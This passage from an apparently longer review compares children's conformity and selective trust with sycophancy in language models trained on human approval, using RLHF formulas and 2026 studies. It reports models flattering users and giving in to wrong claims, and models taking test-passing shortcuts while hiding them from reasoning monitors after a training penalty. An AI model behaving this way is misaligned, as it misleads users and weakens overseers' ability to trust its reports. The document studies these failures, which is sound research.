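In the second experiment, the child played a game right after each of these questions. A toy rabbit stood on one side of a river, with the better of two stickers on the far side. The child had to choose one of the same three strips as a bridge, and only the longest would reach across. All 40 children chose the longest strip every time, including the 22 who had agreed with the women at least once.

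Corriveau and Harris call this "respectful deference", meaning that the children went along with the adults without changing their view of the lines. That is probably right, but the game also gave the children new evidence. A child who had come to believe the women could have noticed that the strip the women chose looked too short for the gap. The children also had more to lose from a wrong answer about the bridge, but no more privacy, since the women were only on film and the same experimenter asked both questions.

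Children who had agreed with the women were more likely to say afterwards that the women were good at judging lines, and to remember them as having pointed to the longest one. They may have been protecting the adults, or they may have remembered less disagreement than there was, much as three-year-olds misremembered how accurate their own teacher had been.

Asian American children agreed with the women more often than Caucasian American children did. Corriveau and Harris give the rates as 40% and 18%, but their published counts come to about 31% and 18%. The difference was statistically significant only when they combined the two experiments, which included just 28 Asian American children. Corriveau and Harris suggest that some families put more emphasis on courtesy towards adults, which would affect what a child says but not what she sees.

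### Flattery

Flattery is even closer to what critics fear from chatbots, because the flatterer tells people what they want to hear. *When Flattery Rears Its Head*, in University of Toronto Magazine, describes experiments that Genyue Fu and Kang Lee published in 2007, in which children aged three to six rated drawings either in front of the artist or when the artist was away. Three-year-olds gave a drawing the same rating in both situations, while many five- and six-year-olds rated it higher when the artist was there. Older children also flattered people they knew, such as a teacher or classmate, more than strangers.

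The drawing was the same whether or not the artist was present, so the extra praise can't have been a response to its quality. The three-year-olds, who didn't flatter, may have been frank or may not have realised that a low rating could upset anyone. Equal ratings don't prove honesty, since a child who calls every drawing lovely would also give the same rating with the artist present or absent.

Four- and five-year-olds can already discount a teacher who praises everything, so children begin to give empty praise at about the age when they learn to recognize it. One skill may help with the other, although none of these studies measured both in the same child.

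Children also seek approval through what they say about themselves. In a 1988 study by Lobel and Levanon, cited by Ma and colleagues (2026) in *When honesty meets modesty*, children overstated how well they had done at difficult games to win their peers' approval.

### What the gap shows

A four-year-old who says "baby" in front of her classmates but points to the mummy in private can still give the right answer. Her classmates have affected what she says much more than what she thinks is in the picture. The same is true of a child who agrees with three women about a line and then builds a good bridge. Researchers therefore need some measure besides what a speaker says in public to tell whether the speaker has been misled or is only being agreeable. This also applies to language models.

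The gap could have a cause other than a desire for approval. Haun and Tomasello note that other research finds children have little understanding of how to manage their image before about age eight. The four-year-olds in their study may simply have learned that they can avoid arguments by saying what everyone else says. An older child who praises a bad drawing may want the artist's approval or may just want to be kind.

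Children may also change their answers sincerely. Bonawitz and colleagues (2020) point out that when an adult repeats a question, a child may reasonably wonder whether the adult knows something the child doesn't, and revise her belief. This could explain some of the agreement about the lines, where the experimenter reminded the child what the women had chosen and then asked again. It explains less of the picture-book results, because any information in the classmates' answers was equally available to a child who pointed.

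These experiments also don't show that approval had trained the children to conform. In the picture-book experiments, the experimenter responded neutrally whatever the children said, and the children agreed with the group less as the session went on. The decline might be a habit fading for lack of reward, as Skinner would have predicted, but Corriveau and Harris, who saw the same decline, think children were losing trust in people who kept getting it wrong. To imitate reward training, an experimenter would have to praise children over many rounds for agreeing with a mistaken group, then check whether their private answers also changed.

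Finally, the children kept a separate private judgement when they could see the answer for themselves. The three-year-olds who kept following the misleading adult in the sticker game couldn't see the sticker. They had no judgement of their own, so what the adult said also determined what they did.

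## What does training on human approval do to a model's accuracy?

Training on human approval makes a language model more accurate when raters prefer true answers and less accurate when they prefer pleasing false ones. Raters do both, and training can turn a slight preference into a large effect. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy, also has other sources, since small open models are already sycophantic before this stage of training. Developers now also use rewards that don't depend on anyone's approval.

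### From pairs of answers to a reward

In RLHF, a reward model learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers. To turn those choices into scores, developers usually assume that every answer has a reward *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(*a* over *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*t*)).

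If two answers have the same reward, the formula predicts that raters will prefer each one half the time. If raters prefer *a* 60% of the time, its reward must be higher than the other answer's by ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41. This difference depends only on how often raters prefer *a*, regardless of whether it is true.

Training the language model on these scores is a compromise. A language model that pursued the highest score at any cost might end up writing strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal solution to this compromise:

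π*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) ÷ β).

Here π₀(*y*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* before this training, and π*(*y*) is the probability afterwards. A smaller β means a weaker penalty, so the rewards have more influence. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the reciprocal of this quantity.) Real training approximates the ideal solution, but the formula shows the direction in which training tends to shift the probabilities.

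### How a 60% preference becomes 93%

Suppose a user says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks how wide it must be. Before RLHF, the model corrects the mistake 80% of the time and otherwise goes along with it. Raters prefer the agreeable answer, 60% to 40%.

With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(0.405 ÷ 0.1), which is about 58. The odds rise from 1:4 to about 14:1, so the model goes along with the mistake about 93% of the time. If raters had preferred the correction by the same margin, the model would give the correction over 99% of the time. The table shows how often the model gives the agreeable answer at other values of β.

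| β | Raters prefer the agreeable answer, 60 to 40 | Raters prefer the correction, 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 0.4% |

A modest change in the raters is enough to reverse the model's behaviour. Suppose some raters recognise the mistake and always choose the correction, while the rest choose the agreeable answer three times out of four. If 20% recognise it, the agreeable answer wins 60% of comparisons. If 47% recognise it, the agreeable answer wins only 40%. So if about another quarter of the raters checked the facts, the model would go from nearly always wrong to nearly always right.

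The result also depends on how often the model agreed with the user's mistake before training. If it had done so only 0.1% of the time, the same training would raise that to about 5%. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect almost disappears when a model gives the same answer whatever the user believes. The risk is greatest on questions where the model's answers already varied.

The kind of answer that wins most comparisons is also not always the kind the trained model gives. Suppose the model has ten equally likely ways of correcting the user. Raters mildly prefer the agreeable answer to nine of them, but they choose the tenth, a clear and tactful correction, over the agreeable answer 99 times out of 100. With β at 0.1, the trained model would give that tenth correction almost every time. Similarly, one flattering answer that raters strongly prefer can outweigh many accurate but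 dull ones.

### What raters prefer in practice

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy in five AI assistants. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they looked for answers that matched the user's views, gave in to the user on factual matters or repeated the user's mistakes. They also examined existing data on human preferences and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026).

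Shapira and colleagues add that people still favored agreement after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. But people may still prefer a true answer to a false one that agrees with them if they value truth more than agreement. When the user is right, an answer that agrees with them has both advantages.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake or to answers that correct it. They took factual questions and added a false belief from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, and the corrections scored higher on the rest.

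They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more answers, the chosen ones became more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. So the same reward model can make answers more truthful on most questions and less truthful on a large minority. One model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it.

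Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes matter, sycophancy should get worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. This arrangement is common in chatbots, where the person who clicks the thumbs-up button is usually the one who asked.

### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

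In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that, after an update, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

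OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release process had no test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' response. It had therefore used approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked.

This is the best-known case of training on approval making a model worse, though OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. It is also evidence that reward training can restrain sycophancy, because OpenAI says the older reward had been doing so.

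### Accurate but less liked

More recent evidence suggests that users still give lower ratings to a model that maintains its position when they disagree. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, by giving it different instructions. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, one was mildly agreeable, one was strongly agreeable, and one had no special instructions. Even without special instructions, the model agreed with users' stated opinions 72 to 80% of the time, on tests where 50% would be neutral.

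Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 for respect and the strongly agreeable version 4.47. For satisfaction, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 and the uninstructed version 4.41. Making the model more agreeable than it already was did not make people like it significantly more.

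These people were discussing opinions, so they were not choosing a false answer over a true one. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in separate tests without human users, and they note that the versions may have differed in warmth as well as in agreement. People may have disliked being contradicted, or only the way the model did it. The experiments with children that used a mean expert and a nice non-expert had the same problem. Training language models to be warm can itself reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy, according to a paper published in *Nature* in April 2026 and cited in *Pander Score* (2026).

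Measurements of sycophancy also depend on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier study by Laban and colleagues in which models changed their answers 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. It also cites evidence that the result changes substantially when the user phrases a belief as a question instead of an assertion. Some changes of answer are reasonable, because a repeated question can be a hint that the first answer was wrong, as Bonawitz and colleagues noted about children.

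### How much sycophancy comes before approval?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to blaming human approval for sycophancy. It tested three small models whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training. The first test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, the second how often it sided with the user on matters of opinion, and the third how often it flattered users or avoided challenging them. In the table, higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

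| Test | Model | After pre-training | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
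| Flatters or avoids challenging | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it in four others. Much of the sycophancy was there before raters' choices had affected the model. A model trained only to continue text may side with the user because the text that follows an opinion was often written by someone who shared it. Training on example answers then added most of the flattery.

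Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than users' preferences, but larger models from other companies may behave differently. Many of the example answers also came from more advanced models that had gone through preference training, so the small models may have learned some approval-seeking from them. And in the preference data for all three models, the preferred answers scored as more sycophantic than the rejected ones on a measure taken from the model's internal activity.

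These findings are compatible with the theory. In the formula, rewards scale the model's existing tendency up or down, and in these models the rewards seem to have been only slightly skewed. Preference training would need more skewed rewards, as GPT-4o's apparently had, to produce something like the 93% in the example.

### Does the model still have the right answer?

A model that agrees with a user's mistake might have lost the ability to produce the right answer or might just not be giving it. The four versions of GPT-5.4-mini help separate these possibilities because they were the same trained model with different instructions. Naveed and Fain gave all four a general knowledge test with no user opinions in it. In a second test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

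| Version | Accuracy with no user opinion | Accuracy after repeated pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly agreeable | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The two tests used different questions, so figures can be compared only within a column. All four versions were about equally accurate without pressure, but under pressure their accuracy ranged from 82% to 9%. The gap between the first two rows is the most informative, because nobody had told the second version to please the user. An instruction can't supply facts the model never learned, so many of the second version's mistakes must have come from giving in to pressure.

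The accuracy-first version may simply have kept its first answers, since it was instructed to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. But keeping a first answer raises accuracy only if that answer was right. The model's first answer is therefore a little like the private pointing of the children who agreed aloud with their classmates, because it shows what the model can say before anyone pressures it.

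Researchers can also look for sycophancy inside the model. A language model produces text by computing long lists of numbers at each step, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that concepts such as truthfulness often correspond to a particular direction in those numbers. They found such a direction for sycophancy by comparing the numbers for answers that agreed with a user with those for answers that didn't.

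When researchers pushed SmolLM3's activity along that direction, its average sycophancy score on 20 test questions rose from 23 to 50 out of 100, and its answers stayed almost as coherent. Pushing the other way lowered the score to 17, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Pushing OLMo 3 toward sycophancy had hardly any effect.

Showing that a model represents the truth while it says something false requires a different test. Researchers can train a probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. They can then check whether the probe still identifies the truth when the model endorses a user's mistake. Success would show that the model contains the information, though it might not use it in choosing its words.

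Probes can also be used to reduce sycophancy, as Papadatos and Freedman did in 2024 by using one to detect agreement and subtracting the result from the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making sycophancy worse. In the Great Wall example, this penalty is 0.41, the same as the reward that agreement had gained, and it returns the agreeable answer to its original 20%. Developers need to know which of the users' beliefs are false to apply the penalty, because otherwise it would also punish a model for agreeing with a user who is right.

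### Penalising what a model admits

A score can also change what a model reveals about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people monitor this reasoning for signs of cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in a test to get a high score. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

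*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and was not used in any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26% during training. If actual shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

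The comparison run makes it likely that the penalty caused the silence. The model need not have intended to conceal anything, because training makes behaviour that avoids the penalty more common, and a shortcut is penalised less often when the model doesn't mention it. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Developers who score a model's candour risk losing the evidence they need to detect when it says one thing and does another.

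### Rewards that check the answer

For some tasks, developers can reward a model without relying on human approval. A proof checker can confirm that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the earlier ones, and a test suite can run a program and compare its results with the correct ones. The reward might be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and lists it as the newest of three main methods for training a model after pre-training. The other two are training on example answers and training on preferences.

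If the reward were 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, the result wouldn't depend on how many people found the wrong answer more pleasant. With β at 0.1 and the same starting odds as in the Great Wall example, the trained model would give the wrong answer about once in 88,000 times.

Training a model on rewards is therefore no longer the same as training it on human approval. In 2025, OpenAI said its reward signals included whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's written rules, and whether users liked them. Some developers also have another model judge answers against explicit rules. A person then no longer rates each answer, although the judging model may have learned its standards partly from people's preferences.

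An automatic checker can reward wrong answers if it checks too little. If a model has to write a program that sorts any list, but the test suite tries only three lists, a program that just stores the three expected results will pass. Shapira and colleagues call a reward that favours wrong answers in such a setting a specification failure, meaning that the developers wrote the wrong test. The shortcuts in Google's training run were similar. A model trained against a weak test learns to pass that test, much as a model trained on approval learns to please the rater. However, developers can fix a test by adding cases more easily than they can change what people like to hear.

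Checkable rewards also can't cover many questions, such as whether a user is right to be angry with a sister or which side to take on a four-day week, because no program can confirm the answers. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by 2.2 percentage points during preference training and by 11.7 points in the final stage, which used verifiable rewards. In Tülu 3, agreement rose by only 1.5 points during the same type of final stage, so the method doesn't always have this effect. But a model can get better at proofs and programs while becoming more inclined to tell users that their politics are correct, because a proof checker's result doesn't depend on how the model talks about politics.

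## Can language models tell reliable sources from unreliable ones?

Language models can usually pick out the more reliable source when they have a short, clear record of right and wrong answers. But they often fail to use what they can detect. A model may recognize an impossible statistic in one test and rely on it in the next, and users can talk many models out of correct answers. Very few studies compare the same model before and after reward training, so how that training affects vigilance toward unreliable sources is mostly unknown.

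### A log of river forecasts

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) reports the test most like the one children take. Six models read about an invented village, Harrow, where Oren and Teo each week make one of two possible forecasts of the river's level. In a log of 20 weeks of forecasts and outcomes, one forecaster was right 18 times and the other 10. Guan swapped the forecasters' names and the order of the log so that neither names nor order could explain the results.

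The models then rated from 0 to 100 how likely claims were to be true. Each claim appeared in two prompts, endorsed by the better forecaster in one and by the worse forecaster in the other. The table shows how many points higher the models rated a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
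| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

All six models favoured the better forecaster on new forecasts. When asked whom to consult, they chose that forecaster 96 to 100% of the time. Children average 67% on this question, but they have to remember who was right, while the models could see the whole log.

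A listener with only the log to go on should rate a forecast about 36 points higher when it comes from the better forecaster. The other forecaster was right 10 times out of 20 on two-way forecasts, which is no better than chance. If we add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to each record, the better forecaster has an 86% chance of being right next time (19 ÷ 22) and the other has 50%. Sonnet and Qwen came close to this 36-point difference, while GPT-5 and Llama gave the log only about half as much weight.

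The other two columns cover explanations of village events. For example, a summer fever might come from the goat pens or from spirits of the burial ground. Five models trusted the better forecaster more on natural causes but hardly more on spiritual ones. Some of that caution is sensible, since predicting the river well is little evidence of knowing about spirits or fevers. But GPT-5 and DeepSeek trusted the better forecaster as much about natural causes as about the river, which looks like a halo effect. Llama did not extend its trust beyond the river, and that may be the most defensible response in the table.

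The models may also have treated spirits as unreal, since they rated spiritual claims between 0 and 7 when nobody endorsed them. Guan therefore told them to answer as villagers in a world where spirits exist, which raised those ratings to between 26 and 63. Four of the five models still gave the forecaster more credit on natural causes, but Qwen no longer did.

The models' answers also depended on how the forecaster claimed to know, not only on how many forecasts were right. In some prompts the better forecaster read a marked post in the water, and in others a river spirit supplied the forecasts. The log was the same, but crediting a spirit cut the forecaster's advantage on natural causes by 5 to 18 points.

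### When a record competes with other clues

Guan's models had little information besides the log. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models a record of five earlier rounds, along with two other AI agents' answers to the current question. One agent had been right in all five rounds and the other had always been wrong. They then trained the models with a reward for correct final answers.

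Afterwards they reversed the agents' roles, so the one with the perfect record now gave wrong answers. A model that followed the record should have gone from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. But when the agents showed their reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. It had learned to judge the current answers and mostly ignored who gave them.

Checking content is one of the two parts of vigilance, and this model did it badly. When both agents were wrong, its accuracy was 48.7% if it saw their reasoning and 5.4% if it saw only their answers. The same model trained to work alone solved 64.9% of the problems. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 37 questions, so the drop to 5.4% is clear but the smaller gaps are uncertain.

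The model was rewarded for being right, not for approval, yet it didn't learn to use the record. When the agents gave only their answers, it could have earned a perfect score by following the reliable one, but it scored 73%.

Zhou and colleagues fixed much of this by splitting the task in two. The model first saw only the earlier rounds and named the more reliable agent, then answered the new question using its own notes about the agents. With an extra reward for naming the right agent, accuracy rose to 81.1% with answers only and 100% with reasoning. When the model saw everything at once, the same extra reward lowered its accuracy because it guessed the agent's name from the current answers.

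Larger models usually identified the reliable agent without this training. When Gemini 3 Flash used the two-step method, reversing the agents' roles lowered its score by over 40 percentage points, which shows that it was relying on the record.

### Sources with a reputation

Outside such tests, models mostly identify sources by name. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told the model that a named news site had given a different figure, and asked again. Published reliability ratings existed for the 132 sites, so a discerning model should have moved its answer further toward the new figure when the site was more reliable.

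The language models hardly distinguished reliable sites from unreliable ones. When two sites differed in reliability, the models moved further toward the more reliable site's claim 51 or 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A site's popularity affected them about twice as strongly as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at telling the sites apart.

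When the researchers had the models rate each site first, the ratings correlated 0.41 with the published ones, so the models had more information about the sites' reliability than they used. The test is somewhat unfair, because a site's reliability on news is weak evidence that it has the right figure for something like the share of Americans who saw God as a judge in 1973. Since the researchers paired sites with true and false figures regardless of reliability, trusting the more reliable sites wouldn't have made the models more accurate.

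Models show stronger preferences when they choose between sources. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of items with equivalent content but different source labels. When recommending papers for a seminar, models chose those labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the topic was health and 19% if it was computer vision. This is a reasonable use of reputation, since the journal's expertise is in medicine.

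Other preferences depended on how the source was named. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when given its full name, but only 53% when given its X handle. Telling models to ignore their source preferences mostly failed. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) also found that models favour popular sources when two sources conflict. Popular sources are often reliable, but a well-known outlet can be wrong, and an impostor can copy its name.

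### Flaws that models notice and then ignore

Sometimes a source's own words show that something is wrong. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In one version, an analyst reported 75%, based on 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03%. A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is, and with 2,400 accounts it should run from about 73.3 to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require around eight million accounts.

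All six models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time when they reviewed this claim alone, though they caught subtler flaws in the marketing and public health versions less reliably. But in the chat, when the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding impossible statistics to a sound description of the method increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did, even though the impossible statistics should have counted against the analyst.

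In the customer chats, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the statistic 12 to 29% of the time. In roughly half to three-quarters of those cases, they still endorsed the analyst.

Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist that named the exact kinds of flaw. The table shows the analyst's influence on a scale from 0, where the model's estimate matched the other sources, to 1, where it matched the analyst.

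| Model | Impossible statistics, no checklist | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, no checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

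Pradhan and Goley call the result blanket scepticism, because every model that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. I think their figures are more encouraging, since the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models.

 The checklist is an unrealistic aid, though, since a user who could write it would already know what was wrong.

Models show a similar gap when another agent advises them. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 played an adviser that knew the right answer and tried either to help or to mislead them.

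On average, the models solved about 71% of the tasks alone, 91% with helpful advice and 31% with malicious advice. When asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, however, their average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. They could often tell that the advice was bad, but followed it when they weren't asked to rate it.

The researchers then built a program that has the model rate each advised action without seeing the adviser's argument, and uses the ratings to update its trust in the adviser. The success rate under malicious advice rose to about 67%. Under helpful advice it fell to about 74%, only three points better than working alone. The program protected the models mainly by making them disregard advice, which is safer than believing all of it but doesn't separate good advice from bad very well.

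### Correction or manipulation?

A user who disputes an answer is also an informant, and may be right. A model that never changes its answer can't be corrected, so counting changed answers doesn't measure vigilance. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on questions that each model answered consistently. A simulated user pushed a wrong answer when the model was right and, in the same style, the right answer when it was wrong.

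They combined the two results in a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of right challenges accepted) − z(share of wrong challenges accepted).

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A model that accepts 90% of correct challenges and 80% of incorrect ones has a d′ of 0.4. A model that accepts 60% and 10% has a d′ of 1.5, so it is much better at telling the two apart, even though it accepts fewer correct challenges.

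GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro did best, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8, and gave in to a wrong user at most 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models had a d′ below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 96 to 100% of challenges, whether they were right or wrong. The same model consulted the better forecaster almost every time in Harrow, so a model can use a clear track record and still give in to a user who is wrong.

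When the user cited a textbook that the model couldn't look up, five of the seven models became more likely to give in, and four of them became worse at telling right challenges from wrong ones. More forceful wording added little, and the GPT-6 models gave in to it less. The right and wrong challenges involve different questions, which weakens the design, because a model may resist better on questions it finds easy without being any better at judging the user.

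Yielding on an answer also didn't predict breaking a rule. In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five models, including Llama, never broke the rule. They could check whether the system had reported the user as verified, but had nothing as definite to check when arguing over a quiz question.

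### Learning reliability during training

In all these tests, the evidence about the source was in the prompt or in what the model already knew. A model might also learn during training which sources to believe, and then absorb more from them later. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found early evidence of this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

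Researchers replaced famous people's names with random strings and trained a small model on questions and answers about them. The model also trained on statements saying which string stood for which person, each starting with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag always matched the answers, while those with the second never did. The model then trained on new statements with both tags, without any questions. Tests showed that it had learned more from the new statements with the first, reliable tag.

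The effect was small but held up across 20 runs, and it was stronger in larger models. Training used only next-word prediction, so a model can begin to favour reliable sources without being trained on anyone's approval. Puzzlingly, when asked directly whom a string stood for, the model did even better with a tag it had never seen. It may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to favour the reliable one, a little like the three-year-olds who avoided an inaccurate speaker but didn't prefer an accurate speaker to a neutral one.

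### Before and after reward training

Most of the models above had already been through reward training, so their failures can't show whether that training was the cause. Robinson and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have made models naively trusting by rewarding them for satisfying users, but they didn't test any models before that stage of training.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, compared pre-trained models with versions that had been trained further. They added claims from a user, a document or both to multiple-choice questions. In the Llama models, the user's influence relative to the document's fell from 1.19 before the further training to 0.85 after it. In the Qwen3 models, it fell from 0.95 to 0.84. If training for approval simply made models defer to users, we would expect the user's relative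 influence to rise.

But some of the documents in this experiment were wrong, so preferring documents doesn't amount to preferring accurate sources. Most of the 27 models tested accepted outside claims too easily. On average, they kept a correct answer only 31 to 41% of the time when a user or document contradicted it. The later training combines example answers with several kinds of reward, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

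The best available comparison is in an appendix to *Trust, but Don't Verify*, which follows OLMo 3 through its training. The table shows how much more influence the analyst had when using a sound method rather than an inappropriate one, and valid statistics rather than impossible ones.

| Stage of training | Sound over inappropriate method | Valid over impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 0.44 | 0.02 |
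| After preference training | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| After verifiable rewards (OLMo 3.0) | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| After more verifiable rewards (OLMo 3.1) | 0.61 | 0.06 |

Preference training slightly weakened the model's ability to discount an inappropriate method, though the change was close to the margin of error. Later training that rewarded verifiably correct answers strengthened that ability. The model was already almost completely insensitive to impossible statistics before preference training began, so that training can't have caused the problem, but it didn't reduce it either.

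This finding covers only one family of models and one kind of evidence, with no record of who had been right. None of these studies ran a more direct test, which would give Guan's log to copies of a model saved just before and just after RLHF. In half the prompts, the worse forecaster could also praise the user. If the model favored the better forecaster less after RLHF, especially when the worse one praised the user, that would be good evidence that training on approval weakens selective trust.

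## Does children's selectivity answer the objection that feedback ties words only to approval?

Children's selectivity answers only part of the objection. It shows that a learner can get plenty of approval and still keep track of who is right. But infants seem to understand their first words long before they can choose reliably between speakers, so selective trust can't explain how words first come to be about things, either for children or for language models.

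### The objection step by step

The approval objection mixes a claim about meaning with a claim about truth. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. What a learner's words are about depends on how the learner came to use them.
2. Pre-training connects a model's words only with other words.
3. Human feedback then makes outputs more likely when people approve of them.
4. People sometimes approve of false statements and disapprove of true ones.
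5. Therefore feedback ties the model's words to approval, and nothing ties them to the world.

People approve of some falsehoods, as the raters in the Great Wall example did, but this doesn't show that feedback ties words only to approval. A bathroom scale that is sometimes wrong still measures weight. A critic needs to show either that approval doesn't depend on the facts at all, or that training never passes this dependence on to the model.

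Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that raters care about facts and that their judgements bring this concern into the training, but argues that the connection with the world belongs to the raters and that the model has it only through them.

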